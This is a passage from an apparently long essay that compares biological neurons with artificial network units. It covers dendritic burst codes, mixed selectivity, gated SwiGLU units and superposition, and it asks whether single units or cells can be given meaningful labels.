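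In the simulations of *Sparse bursts optimize information transmission in a multiplexed neural code*, groups of neurons transmitted two rapidly changing signals this way with very little interference between them. Information per spike was greatest when bursts were fairly rare. Receiving neurons could also separate the signals. For example, a synapse that responds more strongly to the second of two spikes in quick succession gives extra weight to bursts.

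One cell can't transmit a burst fraction at any given moment, because its latest event either was a burst or wasn't. At 5 events per second, it would need ten seconds to produce the 50 events that the group produces in 10 milliseconds. Only the group can therefore transmit the second message when the signal changes rapidly. An experimenter who studied one cell would have to average over many repetitions to detect this message.

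The evidence that brains use this code is still indirect. In awake rats, bursts in layer 5 cells carry information about touch that spike counts miss. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show that the extra information came from the apical dendrites. The code can also be fragile. In the *Self-organization* model, adding a constant input to the dendrites made both signals harder to decode, because the code relied on random fluctuations to keep the cells from firing in sync. *Self-organization* proposes inhibitory synapses that adjust themselves as a remedy.

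Another objection is that many neurons don't produce clearly separate bursts. *Neural burst codes disguised as rate codes* (Williams, Payeur and colleagues, 2021) used information theory and simulations to test how much information is lost when a pattern falls between a burst and separate spikes. As the title suggests, a cell that seems to signal only through its firing rate may still be using a burst code.

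If the hypothesis is right, complex dendrites do give a neuron's output more than one meaning, but each meaning is carried by a different aspect of the spike pattern. An artificial unit that responds to both cats and cars, by contrast, represents both with the same number. A label based only on the neuron's firing rate would be incomplete, and the person using it might never notice.

### A meaning that changes with the task

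Dendrites could also change what the same spike means from one situation to another. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* explores this in a network of biologically realistic model neurons. The synapses that carry sensory signals forward keep the same strengths in every context. Other inputs, which represent the context, trigger NMDA spikes in the dendrites and so change how each neuron responds. The effect resembles

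y = φ( g_c (w·x) + b_c )

where w is fixed, but the gain g_c and the bias b_c depend on the context c. A higher gain makes the neuron more sensitive to its sensory input, and a higher bias brings it closer to firing whatever the input is.

With such modulation, the network could solve problems that are not linearly separable. The network trained its contextual synapses with a Hebbian rule adjusted by an error signal. A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the joint activity of the two cells it connects. Because the sensory weights stayed the same, the network could, in a new context, reuse what it had already learned.

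The ab/cd cell shows how this affects a label. Suppose a represents a face and c a voice, while b is active during one task and d during another. The cell then fires for the face in the first task and for the voice in the second. An experimenter who tests it only during the first task will call it a face cell, which is correct only during that task. A spike is unambiguous for receiving cells that also get information about the task, but for others it could mean either the face or the voice.

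It is uncertain whether dendrites do this in living animals. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* found that soma and dendrites were closely coupled in the mouse visual cortex, and that events confined to single branches were as common in darkness as when the mice saw moving stripes. But the mice were watching passively and had no reason to switch between tasks. The researchers also did not track arousal or attention, and they allow that changes in either could have mattered.

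### What a population gains from mixed cells

A receiving neuron usually has thousands of inputs, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of any one of them. This is the background to Rigotti and colleagues' 2013 case for mixed selectivity. Cells with mixed selectivity can let simple receivers respond to combinations they could not otherwise detect.

Imagine an animal that hears a high tone (x = 1) or a low one (x = 0) under one of two rules (y = 1 or y = 0). Under the first rule it should go left for the high tone, and under the second it should go left for the low tone. It should therefore go left whenever x and y are equal. If one cell represents only x and another only y, no point neuron that receives them can choose correctly, because this is exclusive-or with the answers reversed. Now add a mixed cell that fires only when both are 1, so that its output is xy. The receiver can compute

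1 − x − y + 2xy

which is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 when they differ.

The advantage of mixed cells grows with the number of variables. Three on/off variables can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which combinations a neuron responds to. A point neuron that receives input from one pure cell per variable can implement only 104 of these rules. If it also receives input from mixed cells for each pair of variables and for all three together, it can implement all 256.

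The mixture has to be nonlinear to add anything new, since the receiving cell could add x and y itself. A threshold is nonlinear enough, because max(0, x + y − 1) equals xy when x and y are 0 or 1. A point neuron can therefore produce useful mixed selectivity, so finding mixed selectivity in a cell is not evidence of complicated dendrites.

Mixing also makes it harder to generalize. Suppose a receiver learns, under one rule only, that high tones are dangerous. If a pure cell for high tones drives the receiver, what it learned also applies under the other rule. If each combination of tone and rule has its own cell instead, the receiver has to learn the danger again. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi described this as a trade-off between generalization and discrimination. Populations may need both kinds of cell, so a neuroscientist should expect a single label to fit only some cells.

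### How well words describe single cells

Lad and colleagues tested how many visual neurons can be described in ordinary language. They used recordings from macaque monkeys of 438 cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. Each cell had a digital twin, a model that predicts the living cell's response to pictures. The twin in the TwinProp work instead imitates a simulated cell's response to its synapses.

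The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and took the 15 that excited the cell most. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for every photograph and condensed the 15 captions into a short description of what the cell responds to. One V4 cell, for example, preferred an eye-like shape with strong contrast. An image generator then drew new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the strength of the cell's response to them. For cells with enough background activity, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs that suppressed the cell most.

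A description passed if its best picture, once adjusted in position, size and angle, produced a predicted response in the top or bottom 5 percent of responses to natural photographs. Random pictures adjusted the same way served as a comparison.

| Area and direction | Cells whose description passed | Cells for which random pictures passed |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
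| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The weak result for suppression in V1 may have occurred because precise angles and stripe widths are hard to describe in a caption and hard for an image generator to draw.

These figures leave out the cells that the twins predicted poorly. The researchers kept 84 percent of the recorded V1 cells but only 52 percent of those in V4. They have not yet shown the generated pictures to monkeys. Lad and colleagues warn that the photographs, the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twins share much of their training data, which may favour features that these systems handle well.

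Passing the test also shows only that the description names something that excites the cell, not that the cell responds to a single feature. A cell that responded equally to eyes and car wheels could pass with the description "eyes" alone. Collecting the 15 photographs that evoke the strongest responses, out of more than a million, makes it less likely that a second trigger is missed, but one slightly weaker than the first might not appear among them.

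Of the 205 cells in V4, 166 had enough background activity for the researchers to describe what suppressed them as well as what excited them. Suppose such a cell normally fires 10 times a second, its preferred feature adds 8 spikes, and its suppressing feature removes 8. A rate of 18 then indicates the preferred feature alone, a rate of 2 indicates the suppressing feature alone, and a rate of 10 could mean both or neither. A short label that names one feature would describe only half of that range.

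Lad and colleagues conclude that readable single neurons are more common than the field has usually assumed, though they don't claim to have settled the matter. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* is less favourable to single cells, based on a comparison with directions, which are weighted combinations of many cells. For each cell or direction, the researchers took the five images that activated it most and measured how similar they were to one another. In a more demanding test, a computer had to choose which of two new images would activate the cell or direction, based on their similarity to the images that activated it most.

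They applied the method to existing recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a later visual area important for recognizing objects. One set covered 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, and another covered 159 neurons and 2,100 images of human and monkey faces. In both, directions were easier to interpret than single cells. Some directions responded to faces, others to round objects or to the keys of a keyboard. The earlier study that supplied the face data had concluded that single neurons represent separate, meaningful properties of faces. In the new analysis, some neurons did, but directions matched such properties better.

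The researchers also measured whether adding two cells helped:

synergy(A, B) = II(A + B) − max( II(A), II(B) )

Here II is the interpretability index, the average similarity of the images that evoke the strongest responses. Most pairs had negative synergy, so combining two cells at random usually reduces interpretability. Cells that were already easy to interpret gained the least from being combined with another cell.

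The comparison somewhat favours directions because the researchers found them by grouping images that produced similar activity across the cells, so a direction's strongest images are likely to resemble one another. Their automatic measure of similarity also only approximates human judgment. When they checked it against people's choices for an artificial network, it agreed well only in the early layers, with an AUC of at most 0.71. Directions were easier to interpret than single units even in untrained artificial networks, so the gap alone doesn't prove that learning stored features across several cells.

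The two studies are compatible, since a cell can have a preference that is easy to describe in words and still belong to a combination of cells whose preference is more coherent. The studies also examined different brain areas. Neither measured how complex the cells' dendrites were, so neither shows whether cells with more complex dendrites are harder to label.

### Signals that spikes alone don't reveal

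Some dendritic activity is not a message to other cells. The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in February 2026, on the signals that guide changes in neurons during learning. Chemicals such as dopamine carry the same signal to large groups of cells. Backpropagation in artificial networks is more precise because it calculates a separate correction for each connection. Neuroscientists had doubted that brains could deliver corrections to individual cells.

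To look for such corrections, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues had to know which way each cell ought to change, so they connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a visual display. The mouse received sugar when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active. Within a week, the mice had learned to do this. The researchers imaged the cells' dendrites and somas every day. The dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals, as they should if each cell was getting its own correction. When the researchers inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn.

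Earlier models of dendritic learning had predicted something similar. In the models that Hu and colleagues review, a teaching signal arrives at the apical dendrite and sensory input at the basal dendrites, and the mismatch between them changes nearby synapses. Scheib and colleagues saw another kind of dendritic activity during learning, when mice corrected mistaken licks after the spouts had been moved. The tufts showed distinct activity during these corrections, and activity in the tufts was more strongly associated with the corrections than activity in the somas.

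A recording of spikes alone would have shown the output of Francioni's cells changing over the week, but not the signals that directed the change. Those signals are important for understanding how a neuron learns. A label for the neuron's current output can be correct without them, but it may become inaccurate as the output changes.

The experiment also shows how much an output's meaning depends on what receives it. The researchers didn't know what the chosen cells had originally signalled. The display gave the cells' spikes a new consequence, and the mice learned to use it, although nobody had altered the cells' anatomy.

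### Complexity and meaning vary separately

L4 fails as a general rule because a neuron's output can have a single meaning even when its dendrites are complex. The table gives an example of each combination of computation and meaning. The ab/cd cell belongs in one column or the other, depending on what its inputs represent.

| | Output signals one feature | Output signals several features |
|---|---|---|
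| Simple computation | A point neuron that represents a single quantity a by firing at the rate a + 1 | A unit that adds an input for cats to an input for cars |
| Complex computation | A layer 2/3 cell in the visual cortex that receives inputs for many orientations and fires mainly for one | A hippocampal granule cell whose independent branches are thought to give it several place fields |

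## What an artificial unit contains

Premise L3 of the argument from likeness is that units share the complexity of the neurons they were modelled on. Testing how complex a neuron is takes experiments or long simulations. Anyone can analyse a unit on paper, because the designer's formula is its whole mechanism.

### The standard unit

The unit that Feucht and Bau work through, with an output of 0.666, is one of three in a layer, all of which receive the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The second unit has weights −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05, so its sum and output are both 1.57. The third has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is −3.02, which ReLU turns into an output of 0. This is the only sum in the layer that can't be determined from the outputs.

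Such a unit can still respond to raw input in a complicated way. In 2009, as Feucht and Bau recount, Dumitru Erhan searched for the input to a whole network that produces the largest output from one chosen unit:

x* = argmax h(θ, x), over inputs x of a fixed length

Here h is the unit's output, x is the image, and θ is all the network's weights. In a network trained on handwritten digits, units in early layers responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular positions, while units in late layers responded most strongly to entire digits. A late unit has the same kind of formula as an early one, but it responds to more elaborate patterns because of the layers before it.

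Every unit thus has two input-output functions, one of its immediate inputs and one of the network's input. A tiny network for exclusive-or shows how far apart they can be:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

The last unit only applies a subtraction and a threshold to h₁ and h₂, but its output y is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. One active input gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1, while two active inputs give h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0.

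A neuron also has both functions. The imitation experiments measured how its spikes depend on its synaptic inputs, and Lad and colleagues' digital twins modelled how its firing rate depends on the picture shown. The function from pictures to output may be equally complicated for a late unit and a neuron in the visual cortex. But imitating how a simulated layer 5 cell responds to its immediate inputs took a convolutional network of five to eight layers, while a single unit is enough to do the same for a standard unit.

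### The gated unit

Most current language models use another kind of unit. These models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which contains the units. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced the older kinds in feedforward blocks, and the most widely used version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Noam Shazeer proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A SwiGLU unit computes

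g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The vector x represents the text at the current position, and w_gate and w_up are separate lists of weights. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g is 2, SiLU(g) is about 1.76, so the output a is about 5.3 when u is 3 and about −5.3 when u is −3.

The feedforward block multiplies the unit's output, a, by a third list of weights, w_down, and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text. An output of 5.3 therefore adds 5.3 times w_down, and an output of −5.3 subtracts the same amount. A ReLU unit can't subtract w_down because its output is never negative.

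Since the two signs have opposite effects, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated unit as two features, one per sign. They also derive an input direction for each. When g is large, a is approximately g · u, and a small change in x changes a most along

∇a ≈ u · w_gate + g · w_up

If u is about equal to g, this is g times (w_up + w_gate), and if u is about equal to −g, it is g times (w_up − w_gate). The sum and the difference are the unit's two effective input directions.

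If w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), the input (3, 3) gives an output of 8.6, and (3, −3) gives −8.6. Among other inputs of the same length, (4.2, 0) gives 0 because u is zero, and (−3, 3) gives only −0.4 because the gate is almost closed. The strongest negative output therefore comes from an input along w_gate − w_up. The derivation has w_up − w_gate instead because a gradient points towards higher outputs, here back towards zero.

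The derivation requires g and u to be similar in size. If w_gate and w_up are orthogonal and equally long, the gradient's cosine with their sum is 0.98 when u is 1.5 times g and 0.81 when u is 6 times g. In 300 units from three layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high outputs roughly matched the prediction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add that the two effective directions are nearly orthogonal to each other because w_up and w_gate are. The algebra asks for something else:

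(w_up + w_gate) · (w_up − w_gate) = |w_up|² − |w_gate|²

The cosine between the unit's two effective directions is zero when the two lists of weights have equal length, whatever the angle between the lists. If the lists are orthogonal but one is twice as long as the other, the cosine is 0.6 or −0.6, and the unit's two features overlap considerably.

A unit can represent two features without making its output ambiguous. The unit for cats and cars from the opening section outputs 1 for either, but a gated unit can output a positive number for one feature and a negative number for the other, so later layers can distinguish them.

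The two weighted sums can also test for one concept twice. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the weights of 12 models and found that w_gate and w_up are close to orthogonal in most units. Two orthogonal directions can still both resemble a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). In one unit of OLMo-7B, an open model, both lists of weights match the word "well", and the unit's largest output in their sample came after "Oh" in text that continued with ", well". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. With it, a quarter of all input directions produce a large positive output instead of half, much as a dendritic branch narrows its range by requiring two inputs at once. They chose examples that were easy to interpret, so double checking may be less common in other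 units.

### What the output of a gated unit conceals

A gated unit hides information because it multiplies two values, SiLU(g) and u, and passes only the product to later layers. The output is about 6.0 both when g = 6 and u = 1 and when g = 2 and u = 3.4.

A slightly negative gate also affects the output. SiLU(−1) is −0.27, so g = −1 and u = −3 give an output of 0.8, although both sums have the opposite sign from those behind the 6.0. Gerstner and Schütze found a unit in OLMo-7B that depends on slightly negative gate values. Its positive outputs suppress the word "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once", the gate is slightly negative and u is positive, so the output is negative and the unit promotes "again" instead. The account with two directions covers only large outputs, so it would not include this case.

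The shape of the gate is a design choice as well. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) trained small language models, of 9 and 30 million parameters, with a gate that peaks and then closes, somewhat like the human dendritic spikes that shrink as the current grows. Training went about as well as with SwiGLU. But suppressing high gate values in models already trained with SwiGLU reduced their performance, so those models rely on the range where a is close to g · u.

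The product makes a gated unit more powerful than a standard one. The cell described earlier fires for ab and cd but not for ac or bd, which no point neuron with a rising response can reproduce. If u = a − d and g = b − c, with each input equal to 1 or 0, the gated unit's output is 0.73 for ab, 0.27 for cd, −0.27 for ac and −0.73 for bd, so its sign alone separates the two groups. L3 therefore holds in a weak form, in that a gated unit can compute some functions that once seemed to require dendrites.

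In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few groups of units, called experts, for each position in the text. Shabalin and Piotrowski list Gemma 4 26B-A4B as having 128 such groups of 704 units in each layer, of which 8 are active at a time, plus 2,112 units that are always available. Units in the other 120 groups contribute nothing, even if their own sums would have been large, so when a unit in an expert affects the text depends on the router as well as on those sums.

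### A product compared with two branches

Two dendritic branches often just add their signals, so multiplying two weighted sums can be a poor analogy for how they interact. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes an experiment in which Alon Polsky, Jackie Schiller and colleagues stimulated two spots on the basal dendrites of layer 5 cells. Nearby inputs on the same branch combined along a sigmoid curve, while inputs on different branches summed linearly.

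When inputs do interact, the product usually comes on top of a sum. Li, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Bilinearity in Spatiotemporal Integration of Synaptic Inputs*, derived a rule for the voltage at the soma from a model of a passive cable:

V ≈ V₁ + V₂ + κ · V₁ · V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the responses to each input alone, and κ sets the strength of their interaction. Either input has an effect without the other, but in a gated unit the output is zero if either g or u is zero.

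A closer match is the interaction between the apical and basal dendrites of a pyramidal cell. The bursts that the two produce together multiply the cell's response to its input, according to *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness*, provided that the inputs arrive within about 30 milliseconds of each other. Islah, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity*, reduce this interaction to

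h = ReLU(basal) · (1 + ReLU(apical))

The table compares this formula with a gated unit, treating g as analogous to the apical input and u to the basal input.

| g or apical input | u or basal input | Gated unit | Model of a pyramidal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | 0 |

The apical input can only strengthen a response that the basal input has already caused, whereas a gate can abolish the response. The model cell's output also can't be negative, since it represents a firing rate. Both sums in a gated unit use the same vector x, while apical and basal dendrites receive largely different inputs. Islah and colleagues send the image to one compartment and the context to the other.

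At least one real neuron comes close to multiplying. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded from T4 cells, which signal the direction of motion in a fruit fly's visual system. Two excitatory inputs to a passive membrane add up to less than their sum, as in the saturating branches described earlier. T4 cells get the opposite result by combining excitation with a release from inhibition. Take a cell in which inhibition opens channels without changing the resting voltage, and let the rise in voltage be

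V = 60 · E / (1 + I + E)

where E and I are the strengths of excitation and inhibition relative to the leak through the membrane. With E = 0.5 and I = 2, the rise is 8.6 millivolts. Removing the inhibition without adding excitation gives no rise at all, but doing both gives 20 millivolts, far more than the two separate effects combined.

Groschner and colleagues tested the mechanism by silencing the gene for the inhibitory receptor in T4 cells. Motion 60 degrees away from a cell's preferred direction produced 73 percent of the cell's largest response normally and 90 percent without the receptor. The near-multiplication thus makes the cell's signal more specific, as double checking does for a gated unit. But the near-multiplication depends on one signal reaching the cell at the moment another stops, and the formula for a gated unit doesn't include timing.

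### Units with and without memory

A feedforward unit in a transformer computes its output from the vector x at one position in the text. The same x produces the same output at the fifth word and at the five-hundredth, and the unit stores nothing from one position to the next. The attention block gathers information from earlier positions and adds it to x before the feedforward block uses x. A unit can therefore respond to a word if a particular name appeared a page earlier and not respond to it otherwise.

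A neuron does keep traces of its past inside the cell, so two identical volleys of input can have different effects.

Some artificial networks do contain units with memory. In a simple state-space model, a fixed fraction of a unit's state survives each step and new input is added to it, much as in the leaky memory that Spieler and colleagues built into the ELM neuron. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a gate sets how much of the old state to keep, based on the current input and state. Islah and colleagues used a GRU layer with a state of 128 numbers to retain information about two earlier digits, which helped their network interpret an ambiguous third. The gate in SwiGLU has a different function, multiplying two results from the same moment. Some models combine memory with this kind of multiplication. *Pretraining Without Attention* (2022) suggests that multiplying signals may restore some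 of the interactions a state-space model loses by doing without attention.

If a unit has memory, a label based only on its current input can be wrong, because its output may reflect an input from many steps earlier. In this respect, units with memory resemble neurons more than the feedforward units in transformers do. But the memory is an explicit number that a researcher can record at every step.

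### How many units make a neuron

If imitating one layer 5 cell takes about a thousand units, a unit corresponds more closely to part of a branch than to a neuron. Shapira and colleagues counted about 25 independent NMDA spikes in model human cells. Dividing the seven-layer network's 896 units among 25 subunits gives about 36 units per subunit. The small Branch-ELM model, with 45 internal elements, would give about two per subunit. In Poirazi and colleagues' two-layer model, each thin branch is one unit.

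Whether an artificial unit looks as large as a neuron depends on what is counted. A gated unit in Llama 3.1 8B has two lists of 4,096 weights, or 8,192 in total, about as many as the adjustable parameters in the standard Branch-ELM model of an entire neuron. But all of the unit's weights go into two sums, while the Branch-ELM's parameters also control how its memory changes over time.

The ratio also does not measure how much useful work a neuron does. *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021), a forum discussion, first suggested that people who ignored the ratio might underestimate animal brains relative to artificial networks by a factor of up to a thousand. Geoffrey Irving objected that nobody had run the comparison in reverse. It may take many neurons of either kind, biological or artificial, to imitate one of the other, because the two work differently.

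A rough calculation supports this objection. Suppose neurons firing randomly at 50 spikes per second have to transmit a unit's output within 10 milliseconds. Each neuron fires half a spike on average in that time. Transmitting the output with an accuracy of 10 percent takes about 100 spikes, and therefore about 200 neurons, with a separate group for negative values. By this measure, the unit is more powerful than a single neuron.

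Irving also objected that the ratio might shrink for a whole network, since the units that imitate one neuron could share computations with those that imitate its neighbours. Another participant pointed out that accurately describing a transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, although in a computer it only needs to be on or off. St Jules came to regard a factor of ten as a reasonable guess.

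The ratio is useful for choosing which parts of a brain and an artificial network to compare, but it is a poor guide to what either can do. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 feedforward units, or about 459,000 in total. At a thousand units per neuron, these equal about 460 neurons, not many more than the 302 in the worm *C. elegans*. That result is absurd for a model that can write essays, even though the count leaves out attention.

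### Where the likeness breaks down

L3 is false for standard units and true only in a weak sense for gated ones. The popular version of the warning compares a unit with a whole neuron because the two share a name. If a unit is better compared with a piece of dendrite, the whole cell's complexity is no reason to distrust a label for one unit. Small pieces of dendrite can also have clear preferences, and most of the input spots that Jia and colleagues mapped did.

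He and colleagues, whose description of a unit leaves out gating, add another reason why analogies between brains and artificial networks can mislead. A brain could carry out the same algorithm with many different biological mechanisms, so it makes sense to describe the algorithm separately from the cells. The units of an artificial network are so simple that it is harder to separate a description of the algorithm from a description of the units.

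They also argue that brains may develop more distinct modules if they learn by more local rules than backpropagation, which may make it easier to assign functions to parts of a brain than to parts of an artificial network. A unit that does simple arithmetic can still be hard to label because of how training distributed functions across the network.

### What researchers can observe and change

Experimenters can't record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and its response can vary even when the experiment is identical, as He and colleagues note. In an artificial network, researchers who have the weights can read every unit's inputs, sum and output, and can repeat a run with a single number changed. Gerstner and Schütze classified all the feedforward units in 12 models from their weights alone. People who can use a model only through a company's interface don't have this access.

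Researchers can also find out what later layers do with a unit's output by changing it. Feucht and Bau describe work on a network that generates pictures of churches. Setting twenty units for trees to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels from an image. Raising the output of units for doors made the network draw extra doors, but only in sensible places. The same change in the sky produced no door. The units used the same formula in both places, so the difference must have come from how later layers used the output.

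Such tests can mislead when the rest of the network compensates. He and colleagues call this self-repair and warn that changing a component may not have the expected effect. If a researcher sets a unit to zero and the network's output stays the same, the unit may still have been contributing to that output before other units took over.

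## Why artificial units respond to several features

A feedforward unit has no branches, no memory and no spikes, yet many units respond to unrelated things. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) report in *PURE* that one unit in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and another responds to both printed letters and orcas. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* traces the observation of such units to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Dendrites can't be the cause, so the cause must be how training distributes features across units.

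### Two features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and represents two features with strengths f₁ and f₂. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own unit. Rotating that arrangement by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

At strength 1, feature 1 alone produces an output of 0.71 from both units, and feature 2 alone produces −0.71 from the first unit and 0.71 from the second. Both units now respond to both features, although two units are enough for each feature to have its own. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can recover f₁ as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ as (h₂ − h₁)/√2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that the choice of coordinates alone can make units polysemantic.

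With a ReLU on each unit, the rotation can lose information. If both features have strength 1, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1.41. If feature 2 has strength 2 and feature 1 is absent, h₁ would be −1.41, but the ReLU turns it into 0, and h₂ is again 1.41. Later layers therefore receive the same values in both cases. Without the rotation, the ReLU loses nothing as long as the features are never negative. Aligning features with units therefore gives an advantage during training, which makes the layer's coordinates privileged.

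*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic units to this freedom to change coordinates, but acknowledges that the nonlinear functions in language models somewhat discourage it. Rotation is a good explanation for the vector that passes between a transformer's blocks, which has no privileged coordinates, but an incomplete one for feedforward units.

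### Three features in two units

The best-known explanation for polysemantic feedforward units comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They proposed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they called superposition. Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

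w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is unit 1's response to that feature, and the second is unit 2's. To read feature i, a later layer multiplies the two outputs by the matching numbers in w_i and adds the results. When only feature 2 is active, for example, the reading for feature 1 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is interference, and a ReLU on the reading removes it.

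| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. Each unit responds to at least two features however the triangle is rotated. A unit has no response to a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the unit's axis, and two directions 120 degrees apart can't both be at right angles to the same axis.

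The readings are exact only when one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the units' outputs are 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, both units output 0, as they do when no feature is active.

### Why sparsity makes sharing pay

Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the others, with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. Exactly two features are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), which costs a squared error of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, which costs 3. The expected error of the triangle is therefore

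0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and ignore the third. If the later layer always outputs the third feature's average, p, the expected error is p(1 − p).

When each feature is present in a tenth of inputs, the triangle's error is 0.0165 and the alternative's is 0.09. When each is present in half of inputs, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so sharing gives the larger error. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. The triangle does better when features are rare because its errors occur only when features coincide, which rare features seldom do, while an ignored feature causes an error whenever it appears.

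The triangle's advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, even a feature that appeared alone would produce readings of −0.5 for the other two, giving a total squared error of 0.5. For rare features, the triangle's error would then be about 1.5p, compared with p for the alternative. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

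They also trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was active in every input, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive, about 0.31, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove it. A negative bias can, but it also weakens the signal.

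Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

### What later theory changed

Later work made the account of which features share more precise. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

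C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

When three features form a triangle in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so their capacities add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. Many features get either a full dimension or none, depending on how much they matter to the task.

Sparsity does not always determine whether features share dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that in the simplified model behind the capacity formula, features of middling importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. An on/off feature present in a tenth of inputs has a kurtosis of 8.1, and one present in half of them has a kurtosis of 1. Correlations also matter, because features that tend to occur together can help a later layer reconstruct each other instead of only interfering.

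Theorists also now distinguish storing features from computing new ones. The triangle example involves only storage. If few features are active at once, a layer can store d on/off features in roughly log d dimensions. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any ordered list of d new features, each the logical AND of two inputs, needs a width of at least about √(d log d). Ignoring constant factors, a million features take about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 units to compute. A network that only has to compute one particular list may need fewer units.

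The way training scores errors can affect whether a network learns to share units among features. Shi and colleagues recount experiments in which a network with 50 units had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. An early success depended on an unintended mixing of features in the target. After Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing, a network trained on squared error computed half the features and ignored the others. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, a network with the same unit formula computed all 100, though it underestimated their strengths. Each feature then used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features.

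### Accidents of training

Features can share a unit even when the network has enough units for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. A network starts with random weights, so by chance each feature affects one unit slightly more than the others. Training can strengthen that link until no other unit represents the feature. If two features start out affecting the same unit most, they can end up sharing it.

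*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains the process in a network whose training penalizes activity. Because representing a feature is useful, each weight grows in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Suppose growth adds 10 percent per step and the penalty subtracts 0.01. A weight of 0.2 then rises to 0.21, and a weight of 0.05 falls to 0.045. Eventually every weight except the largest falls to zero.

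Two unrelated features may happen to start with the same strongest unit. With n features and m units, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m

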